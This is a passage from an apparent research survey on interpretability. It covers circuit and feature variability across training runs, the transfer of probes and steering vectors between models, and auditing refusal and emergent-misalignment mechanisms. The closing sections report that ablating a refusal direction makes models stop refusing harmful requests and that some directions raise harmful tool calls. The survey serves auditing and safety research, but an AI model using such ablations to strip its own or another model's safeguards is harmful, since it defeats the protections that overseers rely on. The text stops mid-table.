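Some of the evidence is less clear-cut. Band-specific edges did help their own band slightly more, by 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy. This advantage disappeared when the researchers set the removed signals to zero instead of replacing them with signals from a corrupted prompt, but the larger models then performed near chance, leaving little to measure. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, while circuits found on more common words scored 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the larger size of the rare-word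 circuits. That seems plausible, since the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models on subject–verb agreement, where rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger.

The study covers one model family, two tasks and one way of varying the input. Its circuits consist of edges between whole components, so it could miss differences in which token positions, or which features inside a component, the model uses. It also compares circuits only within a single run of each Pythia model. It therefore shows how much variation the method can produce, but not that differences between seeds all come from the method.

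### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

In a small enough network, we can count the valid explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for networks that compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, including:

(*a* OR *b*) AND NOT (*a* AND *b*)

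(*a* AND NOT *b*) OR (*b* AND NOT *a*)

A full explanation would identify which method the network uses and which neurons carry out each step. Méloux and colleagues checked every possible circuit in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then found 45,543 ways to interpret the circuits' neurons as logical operations that fitted their activations, or about 536 per circuit.

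They also worked in the opposite direction, choosing two algorithms and searching for neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. A placement of those steps in neurons passed if the network responded to interventions as the algorithm predicted. For example, replacing the neurons' values with those from another input had to change the output exactly as changing the corresponding step in the algorithm would. In total, 159 placements passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

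Some of the 85 circuits probably differ only by an unnecessary connection, which would be harmless. But Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation still left more than one. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, up to about four operations.

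A follow-up at a 2026 ICLR workshop, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, also found more equivalent circuits in wider networks. Having a unique circuit was only weakly linked to training methods that encourage sparse connections, and more strongly linked to the complexity of the task. Networks trained on simpler tasks had a single causal pathway but more redundant circuits, much like the Pythia models in the copying experiment.

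These are toy networks, and language models may behave differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues show that multiple circuits persist in models with up to 1.4 billion weights, but they didn't test whether incompatible algorithms can also fit the same circuit in such models. If they can, that would be a bigger problem for anyone trying to locate a function than having multiple circuits, because the intermediate steps would have no definite place.

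### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

Sparse autoencoders have seeds of their own. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several on the same layer of the same model, using the same text in the same order, and changed only the autoencoder's starting weights. Their autoencoders convert an activation *x* into a long list of numbers, keep the *k* largest, and use these to rebuild the activation:

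*x̂* = *D* TopK(*Ex* + *e*) + *d*

Each feature has a row in *E* that detects it and a column in *D* that writes it back. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two autoencoders one to one, once by comparing the rows and once by comparing the columns. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

By this standard, two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each, trained on Pythia-160m, shared 42% of their features. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, with autoencoders of about 131,000 features each, the figure was 30%. The model was the same within each comparison, so all of this variation came from the autoencoders.

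Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some unmatched features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the feature paired with it in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10. A feature's absence from one autoencoder is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks it.

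The 30% figure depends on the autoencoder and how it is trained. Overlap was higher for smaller autoencoders, for those trained longer, and for an older design that penalises the total size of the features instead of keeping the top *k*. Earlier studies using this older design with smaller autoencoders on GPT-2 found that over 90% of features matched. In an earlier post on this work, EleutherAI attributes the disagreement to the many local optima of an autoencoder's training loss, which are solutions that no small change would improve.

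Suppose someone trains an autoencoder on each of two runs of Pythia-160m, aligns the runs' activations, and finds that 40% of the features match. Two autoencoders trained on a single run would have about the same match rate, so this result is not evidence that the models have different features.

Autoencoders that start from the same seed can also create agreement between the features they learn. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They think this probably influenced an earlier study that used the collection to match features between neighbouring layers. Researchers comparing two training runs should therefore train autoencoders with different seeds on each run.

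### When equally accurate networks use different algorithms

Two networks that give the same answers may still have different circuits. Research on modular addition, which works like addition on a clock, shows how hard it can be to tell whether the circuits are the same.

Nanda and colleagues first found a transformer that did modular addition by turning numbers into angles. Chughtai and colleagues then reported a general version of this method in networks trained on the operations of seven mathematical groups, so the networks all seemed to use one algorithm.

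Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, then described two algorithms in networks that added modulo 59 with perfect accuracy. Both place the numbers around a circle. On an ordinary clock, where 10 + 3 = 1, the hours are 30° apart, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The Clock algorithm adds the angles:

300° + 90° = 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. Their coordinates, given by the cosine and sine of each angle, are (0.50, −0.87) and (0, 1), so the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07). The midpoint is 0.26 from the centre, at an angle of 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, which is 1 o'clock again.

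The algorithms differ in how strongly they favour the right answer. For a candidate answer *c*, their scores are:

Clock: cos(30° × (*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(15° × (*a* − *b*))| × cos(30° × (*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the Pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which shrinks as the two numbers get closer to being opposite each other on the clock.

| Sum | Clock score for the right answer | Pizza score for the right answer |
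|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 7 + 1 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

A single Pizza circle can't answer 7 + 1, because the midpoint is at the centre and every candidate answer scores zero. Real networks avoid this problem by combining several frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues reduced their example Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%; with three circles, it was 91.4%. Their example Clock network kept 100% accuracy with three circles. This difference didn't show in the networks' answers until the researchers removed parts.

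Networks with stronger attention tended towards Clock, and those with weaker attention or wider layers towards Pizza. Zhong and colleagues suggest this is because Clock has to multiply the inputs, which attention makes easier, while Pizza needs only absolute values, which neurons can compute easily. But some of their networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers placed the numbers on circles, and the share was lower for deeper ones.

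Two papers in 2025 argued that the apparently different solutions belong to a single family. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) compares the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5 is 14. A prime such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors the way 15 can, so the paper proposes an approximate version. Each neuron fires for a group of candidate answers, neurons with different frequencies pick out different groups, and the combined evidence is strongest for the right answer.

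This description leaves room for different implementations, so Clock and Pizza could both be versions of it. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that the Clock circuit doesn't occur naturally. They analyzed all neurons with the same frequency as a group. In Zhong and colleagues' own Clock and Pizza networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the same filled disc, the shape that Pizza's midpoints make. In a network that received the two numbers' vectors side by side instead of adding them, the inputs formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut).

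This is good evidence that the two kinds of network are more alike than they first seemed. But they could share a disc at the first layer of neurons and still differ later in the calculation, and Zhong and colleagues' two networks did respond differently when circles were removed. As with the sorting circuits, whether the networks use one algorithm or two depends partly on how finely we describe it.

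Some of the disagreement is about how to interpret networks of the same kind. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues studied networks trained under the same conditions as Chughtai and colleagues' permutation networks, but found a different algorithm. As with XOR, two research groups can both have supporting evidence and still give incompatible explanations.

### A test that separates the two sources

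To check whether a circuit's location really differs between runs, we can start by repeating the search within each run, using new prompts each time. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three extractions, or five for models with a billion or more weights. If the method uses sparse autoencoders, their seeds should vary too.

Suppose we record the layer of the circuit's main head in each of *n* extractions per run. The average for each run still contains some noise from the search, which we can subtract:

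real variance between runs ≈ variance of the runs' averages − (variance within runs)/*n*

If the variance within runs is 0.3 and each run has three extractions, search noise alone would give the run averages a variance of 0.1. If their observed variance is also 0.1, we have no evidence that the runs differ. If it is 0.5, about 0.4 remains unexplained.

The previous-token heads in Pythia-14M seemed to form in layer 3 or layer 4 depending on the seed. A useful check would be to score the heads in each run on several separate sets of stories. If a run's top head switches between the layers depending on the stories, some of the apparent difference between seeds comes from the measurement.

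Comparing exact heads or edges also requires working out which heads in one run correspond to which in the other. We should match them on ordinary text rather than on the task, because a match tuned to the task could create the agreement we are trying to measure. We then compare the overlap between circuits extracted from different runs with the overlap between repeated extractions from the same run. If extractions from the same run overlap by 0.44 on average and extractions from different runs by 0.42, nearly all the disagreement between runs comes from the search method.

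The last step is to test whether the circuit transfers. We translate run A's circuit into run B's head numbers, keep only those edges in run B, and measure run B's accuracy. We compare this with the accuracy of run B's own circuit and of a control circuit that uses the same layers but random heads within them. The circuit transfers only if the translated version does about as well as run B's own and much better than the control.

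| Overlap between runs | Translated circuit | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as within a run | Works | No detectable difference in location |
| Lower than within a run | Works | Run B has both routes, but the searches tended to keep different ones |
| Lower than within a run | Fails | The circuit is elsewhere, the algorithm differs, or the matching failed |
| Same as within a run | Fails | The matched heads do different work |

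A circuit that works after translation might still use a different algorithm. We can check for this by removing the same parts from both runs' circuits and comparing which examples each circuit then gets wrong, as with the Clock and Pizza networks.

Two controls would test the whole procedure. It should find no difference between a run and the same run with its head numbers shuffled, but it should find a difference between the circuits for copying and for the memorised table in the two-rule models.

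Five extractions from each of the ten Pythia-410m runs would take about 490 GPU-hours, which is manageable. This estimate assumes the same average compute per circuit as Bayat Makou and colleagues, who used about 736 GPU-hours for 75 circuits, or just under ten each.

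## Which interpretability tools carry over from one model to another

Someone who has found a circuit in one model, or trained a probe on it, would usually like to reuse that work on the next model. Whether this is possible depends on how the tool specifies a location:

| What the tool specifies | Example | What must be the same in both models |
|---|---|---|
| Head numbers | A list of the heads in a circuit | Which function each numbered head has |
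| A layer | "Train the probe on layer 20" | The layer, or relative depth, where the information is available |
| A direction | A steering vector | The information in the residual stream, up to a change of coordinates |
| A search procedure | ACDC with a set of prompts | The ability itself, and a way to measure it |

The requirements get weaker down the table, but the work needed for each new model grows.

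### Head numbers and layers

A list of head numbers carries over from Llama-7B to its fine-tuned descendants, but between independent runs someone has to match the heads first.

A layer carries over more easily. If two models have different numbers of layers, the usual rule is to look at the same relative depth. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, provide a rough check of this rule. They studied language models that can call software tools, and looked for the layer where a probe best predicted that a model was about to make a harmful call. They did this separately for a smaller and a larger model in each of three families:

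| Family | Best layer in smaller model | Best layer in larger model | Relative depths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 19 of 32 | 41 of 64 | 0.59 and 0.64 |
| Ministral 3 | 22 of 34 | 21 of 40 | 0.65 and 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 | 27 of 32 | 79 of 80 | 0.84 and 0.99 |

A researcher relying only on relative depth would have missed the larger model's best layer by about 3, 5 and 11 layers. Some of this error may be noise, since the data for choosing Qwen's layers contained only two harmful responses from the smaller model and four from the larger one. A few examples can also shift the best layer a long way if a probe works about equally well in many layers.

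*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) matched layers by how strongly their activations correlated. The residual stream halfway through Pythia-70m best matched the stream after layer 4 of 12 in Pythia-160m, and the stream halfway through GPT-2 small best matched the stream after layer 10 of 24 in GPT-2 medium. Both matches were less than halfway through the larger model.

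A layer may also have no single counterpart. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained a small network to predict one model's activations from another's. They did this for all 42 ordered pairs of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The prediction for layer *l* of the target model is

*F*(Σ *α*ₗⱼ*x*ⱼ), summed over the source model's layers *j*

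where *x*ⱼ is the source model's vector after layer *j*, the weights *α*ₗⱼ add up to 1, and *F* is a learned function that converts from one model's coordinates to the other's. The largest weights lay near the same relative depth, but they were spread over a band of neighbouring layers. Between models of similar size, the prediction was closer to the right target vector than to any other 83% of the time, compared with 73% when each layer could use only its counterpart at the same relative depth.

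Averaging several layers with similar contents may simply give a less noisy prediction, so this doesn't show that functions are spread over a band of layers. The same relative depth is a reasonable place to start looking, but a researcher should also check the layers around it.

### How to move a direction

Directions need more work, because the residual streams of independent runs differ by an arbitrary rotation. To move a direction from model A to model B, a researcher first runs both models on the same texts and records the vectors at the chosen layers. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the two models' vectors for text *i*, the next step is to find the matrix *M* and the offset *m* that minimise

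Σ ‖*Ma*ᵢ + *m* − *b*ᵢ‖²

This is an ordinary linear regression. If the two streams have the same number of dimensions, the researcher can require *M* to be a rotation, which makes overfitting less likely.

A steering vector *v* is usually the difference between two average activations, such as those for plural and singular sentences. The offset cancels out of a difference:

(*M*(*a* + *v*) + *m*) − (*Ma* + *m*) = *Mv*

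So the vector to use in model B is *Mv*. To see why the original vector fails, suppose two models have only two dimensions each, and record whether a sentence is plural and whether it is in the past tense:

| Sentence | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The dog barks | (0, 0) | (5, 5) |
| The dogs bark | (2, 0) | (5, 7) |
| The dog barked | (0, 2) | (3, 5) |
| The dogs barked | (2, 2) | (3, 7) |

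In model A, the steering vector for "plural" is (2, 0). If we add it unchanged to model B's vector for "The dog barked", we get (5, 5), which represents "The dog barks". The vector has changed the tense instead of making the subject plural.

The regression would give model B's vectors as model A's after a quarter turn, plus an offset of (5, 5). The quarter turn changes the steering vector (2, 0) into (0, 2). Adding this to (3, 5) gives (3, 7), or "The dogs barked", as intended. If we also added the offset, the steering vector would be (5, 7) and the result (8, 12), which matches none of the sentences.

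Chen et al. and Bonás et al. leave out the offset for this reason. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das et al., 2025) includes it in its formula, which adds the same constant vector to every vector being transferred.

Probes travel the other way. Instead of moving the probe to model B, we can map model B's activations into model A's coordinates and apply the original probe there. If the probe computes *w*·*a* + *c*, and the map from B to A is *Nb* + *n*, the result is

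*w*·(*Nb* + *n*) + *c* = (*N*ᵀ*w*)·*b* + (*w*·*n* + *c*)

This is the same as using a new probe on model B with weights *N*ᵀ*w*, and here the offset matters. In the example, a probe on model A might classify a sentence as plural if the first number is above 1. Applied directly to model B, it would classify all four sentences as plural. After mapping, it tests whether model B's second number is above 6, which classifies all four correctly.

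The last step is a causal test, because a map can predict most of the activations well and still miss the one direction that matters. The researcher adds the mapped vector while model B generates text, then compares the effect with that of random vectors of the same length and that of a vector built directly from model B's activations.

### Fine-tuned relatives

A fine-tuned model can often use its base model's directions without a map between the two models. For example, copying activations from fine-tuned models into Llama-7B improved its performance. McCann also cites Kissane and colleagues, who found that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model work on its chat version after light further training.

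Shared ancestry helps less if much of the training comes after the two models separate. McCann took two checkpoints from one Pythia-70m run, at steps 3,000 and 143,000, and tested an autoencoder trained at one checkpoint on both. Its explained variance was 0.91 on its own checkpoint and −0.86 on the other. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average activation scores 0. A fitted rotation raised the second score to 0.73. This is one comparison at one layer, but it shows that an autoencoder can need a fitted map even between two checkpoints of the same run.

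McCann compared a much smaller transformer about halfway through training with its finished version, and the autoencoder scored between 0.90 and 0.95 without any rotation.

### Independent runs of one architecture

McCann's *Polymorphism Is Rotation* applies an autoencoder trained on one run of Pythia-70m to the other eight runs. Without any alignment between runs, average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer and was negative from the third layer on. Rotating each run's activations to fit those of the first run raised the scores to between 0.85 and 0.99.

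Reconstruction is a lenient test, though. In the smaller transformer, an autoencoder scored 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. A high score after rotation may therefore show only that the two runs' activations have a similar overall spread.

A stricter test is whether a feature fires on the same tokens in both runs. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation between a feature's activity in two runs was below 0.1 without rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 with it. Depending on the layer, 15 to 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5 after rotation. Rotation recovers much of the shared structure, but a description of a feature in one run may well not fit the corresponding feature in another.

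Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each run. Before any rotation, nearly every feature in the middle layers had a close match in the other run's autoencoder, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9. If the runs' directions were unrelated, the best match among several thousand features in 512 dimensions would have a cosine below 0.2. McCann explains the result by proposing that the autoencoders write features in matching directions but read them in different ones. The autoencoders may also have had the same starting weights, with many features barely moving from them.

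McCann applied three unrotated steering vectors, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, to other runs. They changed those runs' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the predictions of the run they came from. The measure shows how much the predictions changed, but not whether they became, say, more positive. So the unrotated vectors disrupted the other runs, but McCann didn't test whether rotated ones would have steered them.

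McCann predicts that, after rotation, tools based on activations will transfer better than tools based on weights or individual components. The reasoning is that many different sets of weights can produce the same activations. If so, a probe will transfer as long as the activations match, but a claim about the effect of removing a particular head will transfer only if the models also divide the computation among their components in the same way.

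The evidence for this prediction comes from the smaller transformer, which has two layers and about 104,000 weights and learned to track nested brackets. McCann aligned four runs with a fifth by reordering their heads and neurons and rotating their streams, then used the effect of removing each of ten components in the fifth run to predict the effect in the others. The predictions correlated with the actual effects at 0.52 to 0.69, well below the 0.99 standard McCann had set in advance. Rotated activations, by contrast, gave reconstruction scores of about 0.98.

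I would expect the prediction to hold, but this is weak support for it.

A correlation across ten components is imprecise, and the two kinds of score aren't comparable, especially because reconstruction was such an easy test. All five runs also shared the same fixed input and output weights, which independent runs normally don't. McCann didn't repeat the component test between runs of Pythia-70m, and calls for testing the rotation account on models with at least 10 billion weights.

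### Models of different sizes and families

Most tests of mapped steering vectors have used models of different sizes from one family, which usually share a tokenizer and have similar training data. Chen and colleagues started a computation in one model, mapped the residual stream into a second model partway through, and finished the computation there. When they mapped from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, the loss was 3.08, about the same as GPT-2 small's own 3.07 and worse than GPT-2 medium's 2.77. The map preserved the information GPT-2 small had computed, but couldn't add the extra information that GPT-2 medium's own earlier layers would have computed.

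Probes transferred well in tests on eight classification tasks. A probe trained on Pythia-70m was about as accurate on mapped activations from Pythia-160m as a probe trained on Pythia-160m directly. Steering vectors transferred less reliably. Vectors that make Google's Gemma 2 models answer in another language were moved between the versions with 2 and 9 billion weights. They worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others, with better results for more common languages.

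Features that track sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently between the GPT-2 models, while those that track meaning tended to transfer either very well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings, which have no counterpart in a smaller model.

Bello and colleagues took vectors that control whether a model refuses harmful requests and mapped them between the same two sizes of Gemma 2. Whichever size they came from, the mapped vectors had about the same effect as vectors built in the receiving model. The test was small, with 15 responses at each steering strength, and the researchers first searched for layers where steering worked in both models. They also describe concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues, who mainly used a nonlinear map and had mixed or negative results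 with linear ones, so it is unclear how often a linear map is enough.

Bonás and colleagues fitted their maps only on harmless prompts, so the maps couldn't have been tuned to the behaviour under test. Subtracting a mapped direction for harmful tool calls lowered the rate of such calls by 7.7 percentage points in Ministral-3-14B and by 35.2 points in Llama-3.1-70B. Random directions of the same strength changed the rates in the larger models by at most 1.6 points.

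In another, less reassuring control, they built a direction the same way but shuffled the labels recording which prompts had led to harmful calls. Adding this direction to Llama-3.1-70B raised the rate of harmful calls by 46.5 points, compared with 27.5 for the real mapped direction. Some of the effect in that model may therefore come from something the prompts have in common rather than from a specific representation of harmful action. The estimates also depend on which AI model judged the responses, ranging from 12.4 to 38.6 points for the reduction in Llama-3.1-70B.

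Sudakov and colleagues tested transfer both within and between model families. They transferred probes that detect when a model is about to give a false answer, and measured how often the probes scored a random false answer higher than a random true one, where chance is 0.5. The mapped probes averaged 0.66 to 0.69, depending on the models' relative sizes, so they did only somewhat better than chance. Using a single layer at the same relative depth gave 0.65 to 0.66. Learning which layers correspond improved the map's predictions of activations most when the models came from different families.

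### One dictionary for several models

Researchers can also train one sparse autoencoder on several models at once, instead of moving directions one at a time. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given feature number, such as 500, is meant to represent the same thing in all of them. A feature can then keep the same number and description even if its direction is completely different in each model.

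Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for the final layers of three image models. At each training step, they picked one model *i* at random, encoded its activations *a*ᵢ with its encoder *E*ᵢ, and used every model's decoder *D*ⱼ to reconstruct that model's activations. The loss was

Σ ‖*a*ⱼ − *D*ⱼ*E*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ)‖, summed over the models *j*

A feature lowers this loss most if it helps reconstruct the activations of all three models. Of the 6,144 features, over 1,000 fired about equally often in each model. Others were specific to one model, such as DinoV2's features for converging perspective lines.

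Only 23 to 38% of the shared features matched a feature (cosine similarity above 0.5) in an autoencoder trained on one of the models alone. This could mean that joint training creates features that the individual models don't use. But autoencoders trained separately on the same model also differ in many of their features, so a low match rate is weak evidence for that.

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) built a shared dictionary for four language models from different developers, each with about 1 billion weights. The dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate autoencoders. When the 128 most active features for a piece of text were selected separately for each model, an average of 59 were common to all four. For 88 of the 90 features examined, a single description fitted all four models.

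Scores for how strongly a feature influences the output matched less well, with an average correlation of 0.48 between models. Two models can therefore represent the same thing but use it differently, which matters more for steering than for probing.

The researchers then froze the dictionary and trained new encoders and decoders to attach further models to it. These included Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a fine-tuned relative of one of the original four, and Hunyuan-1.8B, from an unrelated developer. For both, the shared dictionary explained about as much variance as the model's own autoencoder (100.6% and 101.0% as much, respectively). Being related to an original model gave Llama no advantage, probably because each new model gets its own encoder and decoder.

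Training directly rewards some of this agreement, because each model's features have to help reconstruct the others. The results also come from a single depth, about 85% of the way through each model. Ognev and colleagues report that reconstruction between models differed when they used the middle layers.

### Translation without paired texts

All these methods require both models to process the same inputs. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) introduces vec2vec, which doesn't. It works on embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and learns to translate between two models' vectors without any record of which vectors come from the same text. This is possible in principle because a cloud of points with a distinctive shape fits onto a copy of itself in only one way, just as two unlabeled maps of the same islands can be lined up by their coastlines.

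In one test, vectors translated from one embedding model to another had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 with the second model's own vectors for the same texts. Among 8,192 candidates, the correct vector was the closest to the translated one 99% of the time. Without translation, the correct vector's average rank was about 4,169, close to the 4,096 expected by chance. This is strong evidence that the two embedding models arrange texts in similar ways, but the test covered only their final outputs.

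### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, explain such similarities by proposing that different networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". Part of their evidence is that as image models and language models get larger, they agree more on which things are similar. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains, the test is whether two models place the same data points close together, which doesn't require their directions to match.

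Some critics question how similarity between models is measured. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models has appeared only with one measure, which counts the nearest neighbours the models share. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) offers an "Aristotelian" alternative. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), that paper objects that some of the apparent convergence may come from chance correlations, which become more likely as models grow.

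Other papers accept the similarity but dispute how it is interpreted. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that correlations can't settle what a network represents. A feature that responds to cats and sometimes to small dogs could represent cats and make mistakes, or it could represent "cat or small dog". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that representations can't converge to the supposed end point, because it is a probability distribution over events in the world and not a representation.

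A linear map works for moving interpretability tools between two models if the models arrange inputs in similar enough ways, whether that similarity reflects reality or just similar training data.

### Why similar geometry doesn't fix a circuit's layer

Measures of overall geometry compare what the residual stream contains, and this says little about which layer put it there. Suppose two runs each have 100 independent features of equal strength in their streams, one of which is whether the subject is plural. Run A adds this feature in layer 8, and run B adds it in layer 10. After layer 9, run A has all 100 features and run B has 99. The CKA similarity between the two streams is then

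99/√(100 × 99) ≈ 0.995

The similarity is exactly 1 after layer 10, and it barely changes even though the circuit is in a different layer in each run. With thousands of features, it would change even less.

A successful map between two runs doesn't show that they compute a feature in the same layer. A probe for "plural" may transfer from layer 12 of one run to layer 12 of another even if the first run computed grammatical number in layer 3 and the second in layer 11.

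### Searching again in each model

A search procedure, such as ACDC or a fresh probe in every layer, doesn't need any location to stay the same. It does need the second model to have the ability, and it needs enough examples of the behaviour to measure. Bonás and colleagues compared directions they had mapped from a smaller model with directions they built from the larger model's own responses. The table gives the increase in harmful tool calls, in percentage points, when they added each direction:

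| Larger model | Mapped from smaller model | Built in larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 | 0.9 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 3.6 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 27.5 | 76.8 |

The steering strength was chosen separately for each direction, and in Llama-3.1-70B the direction built in the larger model was applied at twice the strength, so the columns don't compare the directions alone. Still, the newly built direction had the larger effect in two of the three models.

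The exception, Qwen3.5-27B, rarely made harmful calls in the first place. Building a direction from a model's own behaviour requires examples of that behaviour, and a model that rarely produces it may provide too few. A direction mapped from a model that produces the behaviour more often can avoid this problem if both models represent the behaviour similarly.

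## What an auditor can assume about where a safety-relevant mechanism sits

Suppose an auditor has found the parts of one language model that make it refuse harmful requests, deceive, or pursue a hidden objective the developer never intended, and now has to check a second model. What the auditor can assume about the mechanism's location depends on whether the second model was fine-tuned from the first, retrained from scratch with the same architecture, or built with a different architecture.

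Refusal is the best-studied example. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared how 13 chat models processed harmful and harmless instructions. At each layer, and at several token positions after the instruction, they subtracted the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. For each model, they kept the direction that best controlled refusal. If *r* is this direction, scaled to length 1, they ablated it by replacing every vector *x* in the residual stream with

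*x* − (*r*·*x*)*r*

This removes the part of *x* that points along *r*. The models then largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding *r* instead made the models refuse harmless requests, including one about the benefits of yoga.

Refusal may have more than one location in a single model. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) separates the refusal direction of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT into two components. Removing the component for harmful requests had almost no effect at layer 9 but a clear effect at layers 20 and 31. Removing the component for self-referential prompts had a similar effect at all three layers.

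### A fine-tuned descendant

Circuits mostly stay in the same attention heads during fine-tuning, so an auditor looking for a circuit in a fine-tuned model has good reason to start with the heads it used before fine-tuning. For hidden objectives, the closest evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics.

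Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on extreme-sports recommendations. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from a misaligned model into the original, and measured how far this moved the original's activations in the misaligned direction. Of the 368 heads they tested, the same three were in the top five for all three models. If each top five had been drawn at random, the chance of any head appearing in all three would have been about 1 in 1,000.

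They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model and counted misaligned answers:

| Fine-tuned on | No heads replaced | Top five replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

An auditor who knew the heads from one of these models would have found much of the mechanism in the other two. But some misalignment remained in every model, and the test used only nine prompts.

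Directions also carry over between models fine-tuned from the same starting point. According to Haseeb and Tahir, Soligo and colleagues found similar misalignment directions in separately fine-tuned models and used them to suppress misalignment across models.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) offers the explanation that the relevant directions exist before the harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answers under two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. For four unrelated topics, the differences in activations between the two prompts lay largely in one small shared subspace. Removing this subspace throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference.

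Editing the weights after fine-tuning worked less well. In the clearest of three attempts, misalignment came back as easily as in an unedited model, and about 97% of the structure re-formed in the subspace Nadaf had cleared. An auditor who checked that subspace just after the edit could have wrongly concluded that the problem was gone.

Further training can also change what a direction does without moving it far. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that after Mistral-7B was fine-tuned on several tasks in a row, its new refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.74 with the original. But the refusal rate had fallen from 72% to 15%, and ablating the new direction increased refusals instead of reducing them. With a training method that replayed earlier examples, the direction was about as similar to the original (0.72), yet the model refused 99% of the time and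 ablation still removed 19% of refusals. So an auditor has to test both whether the direction is still there and whether it still controls refusal.

A mechanism's location in the first model is less useful to an auditor when that model is a base model with no safety training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared the refusal direction in the open model OLMo-3 with its nearest equivalent in the base model and found a cosine similarity of only 0.155. Most of the direction apparently formed after pretraining.

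### A retrained copy

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on retrained copies in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They know of no earlier study that compared refusal across pretraining runs on the same data, and no such comparison seems to exist yet for deception or emergent misalignment.

They started with three models of 1 billion weights that differed only in their pretraining seed. They gave four copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which produced 12 models. They then repeated Arditi and colleagues' search in each of the 12, over seven token positions and the first 12 of 16 layers.

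The best layer for the refusal direction was fairly consistent. It was 9, 10 or 11 in every model (counting from 0), a relative depth of 0.56 to 0.69. The best token position varied across almost the whole range. No single combination of layer and position passed the standard checks in all 12 models. The checks require that adding the direction causes refusals and that ablating it barely changes the model's answers to harmless prompts. The best fixed choice, layer 11 at the second-to-last token, passed in only five of the 12 models, and in 14 of 72 models pretrained on other data.

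To see how much this matters, we can compare the share of plainly harmful requests that the models did not refuse:

| Pretraining run | Before ablation | Direction from the model's own best location | Direction from the fixed location |
|---|---|---|---|
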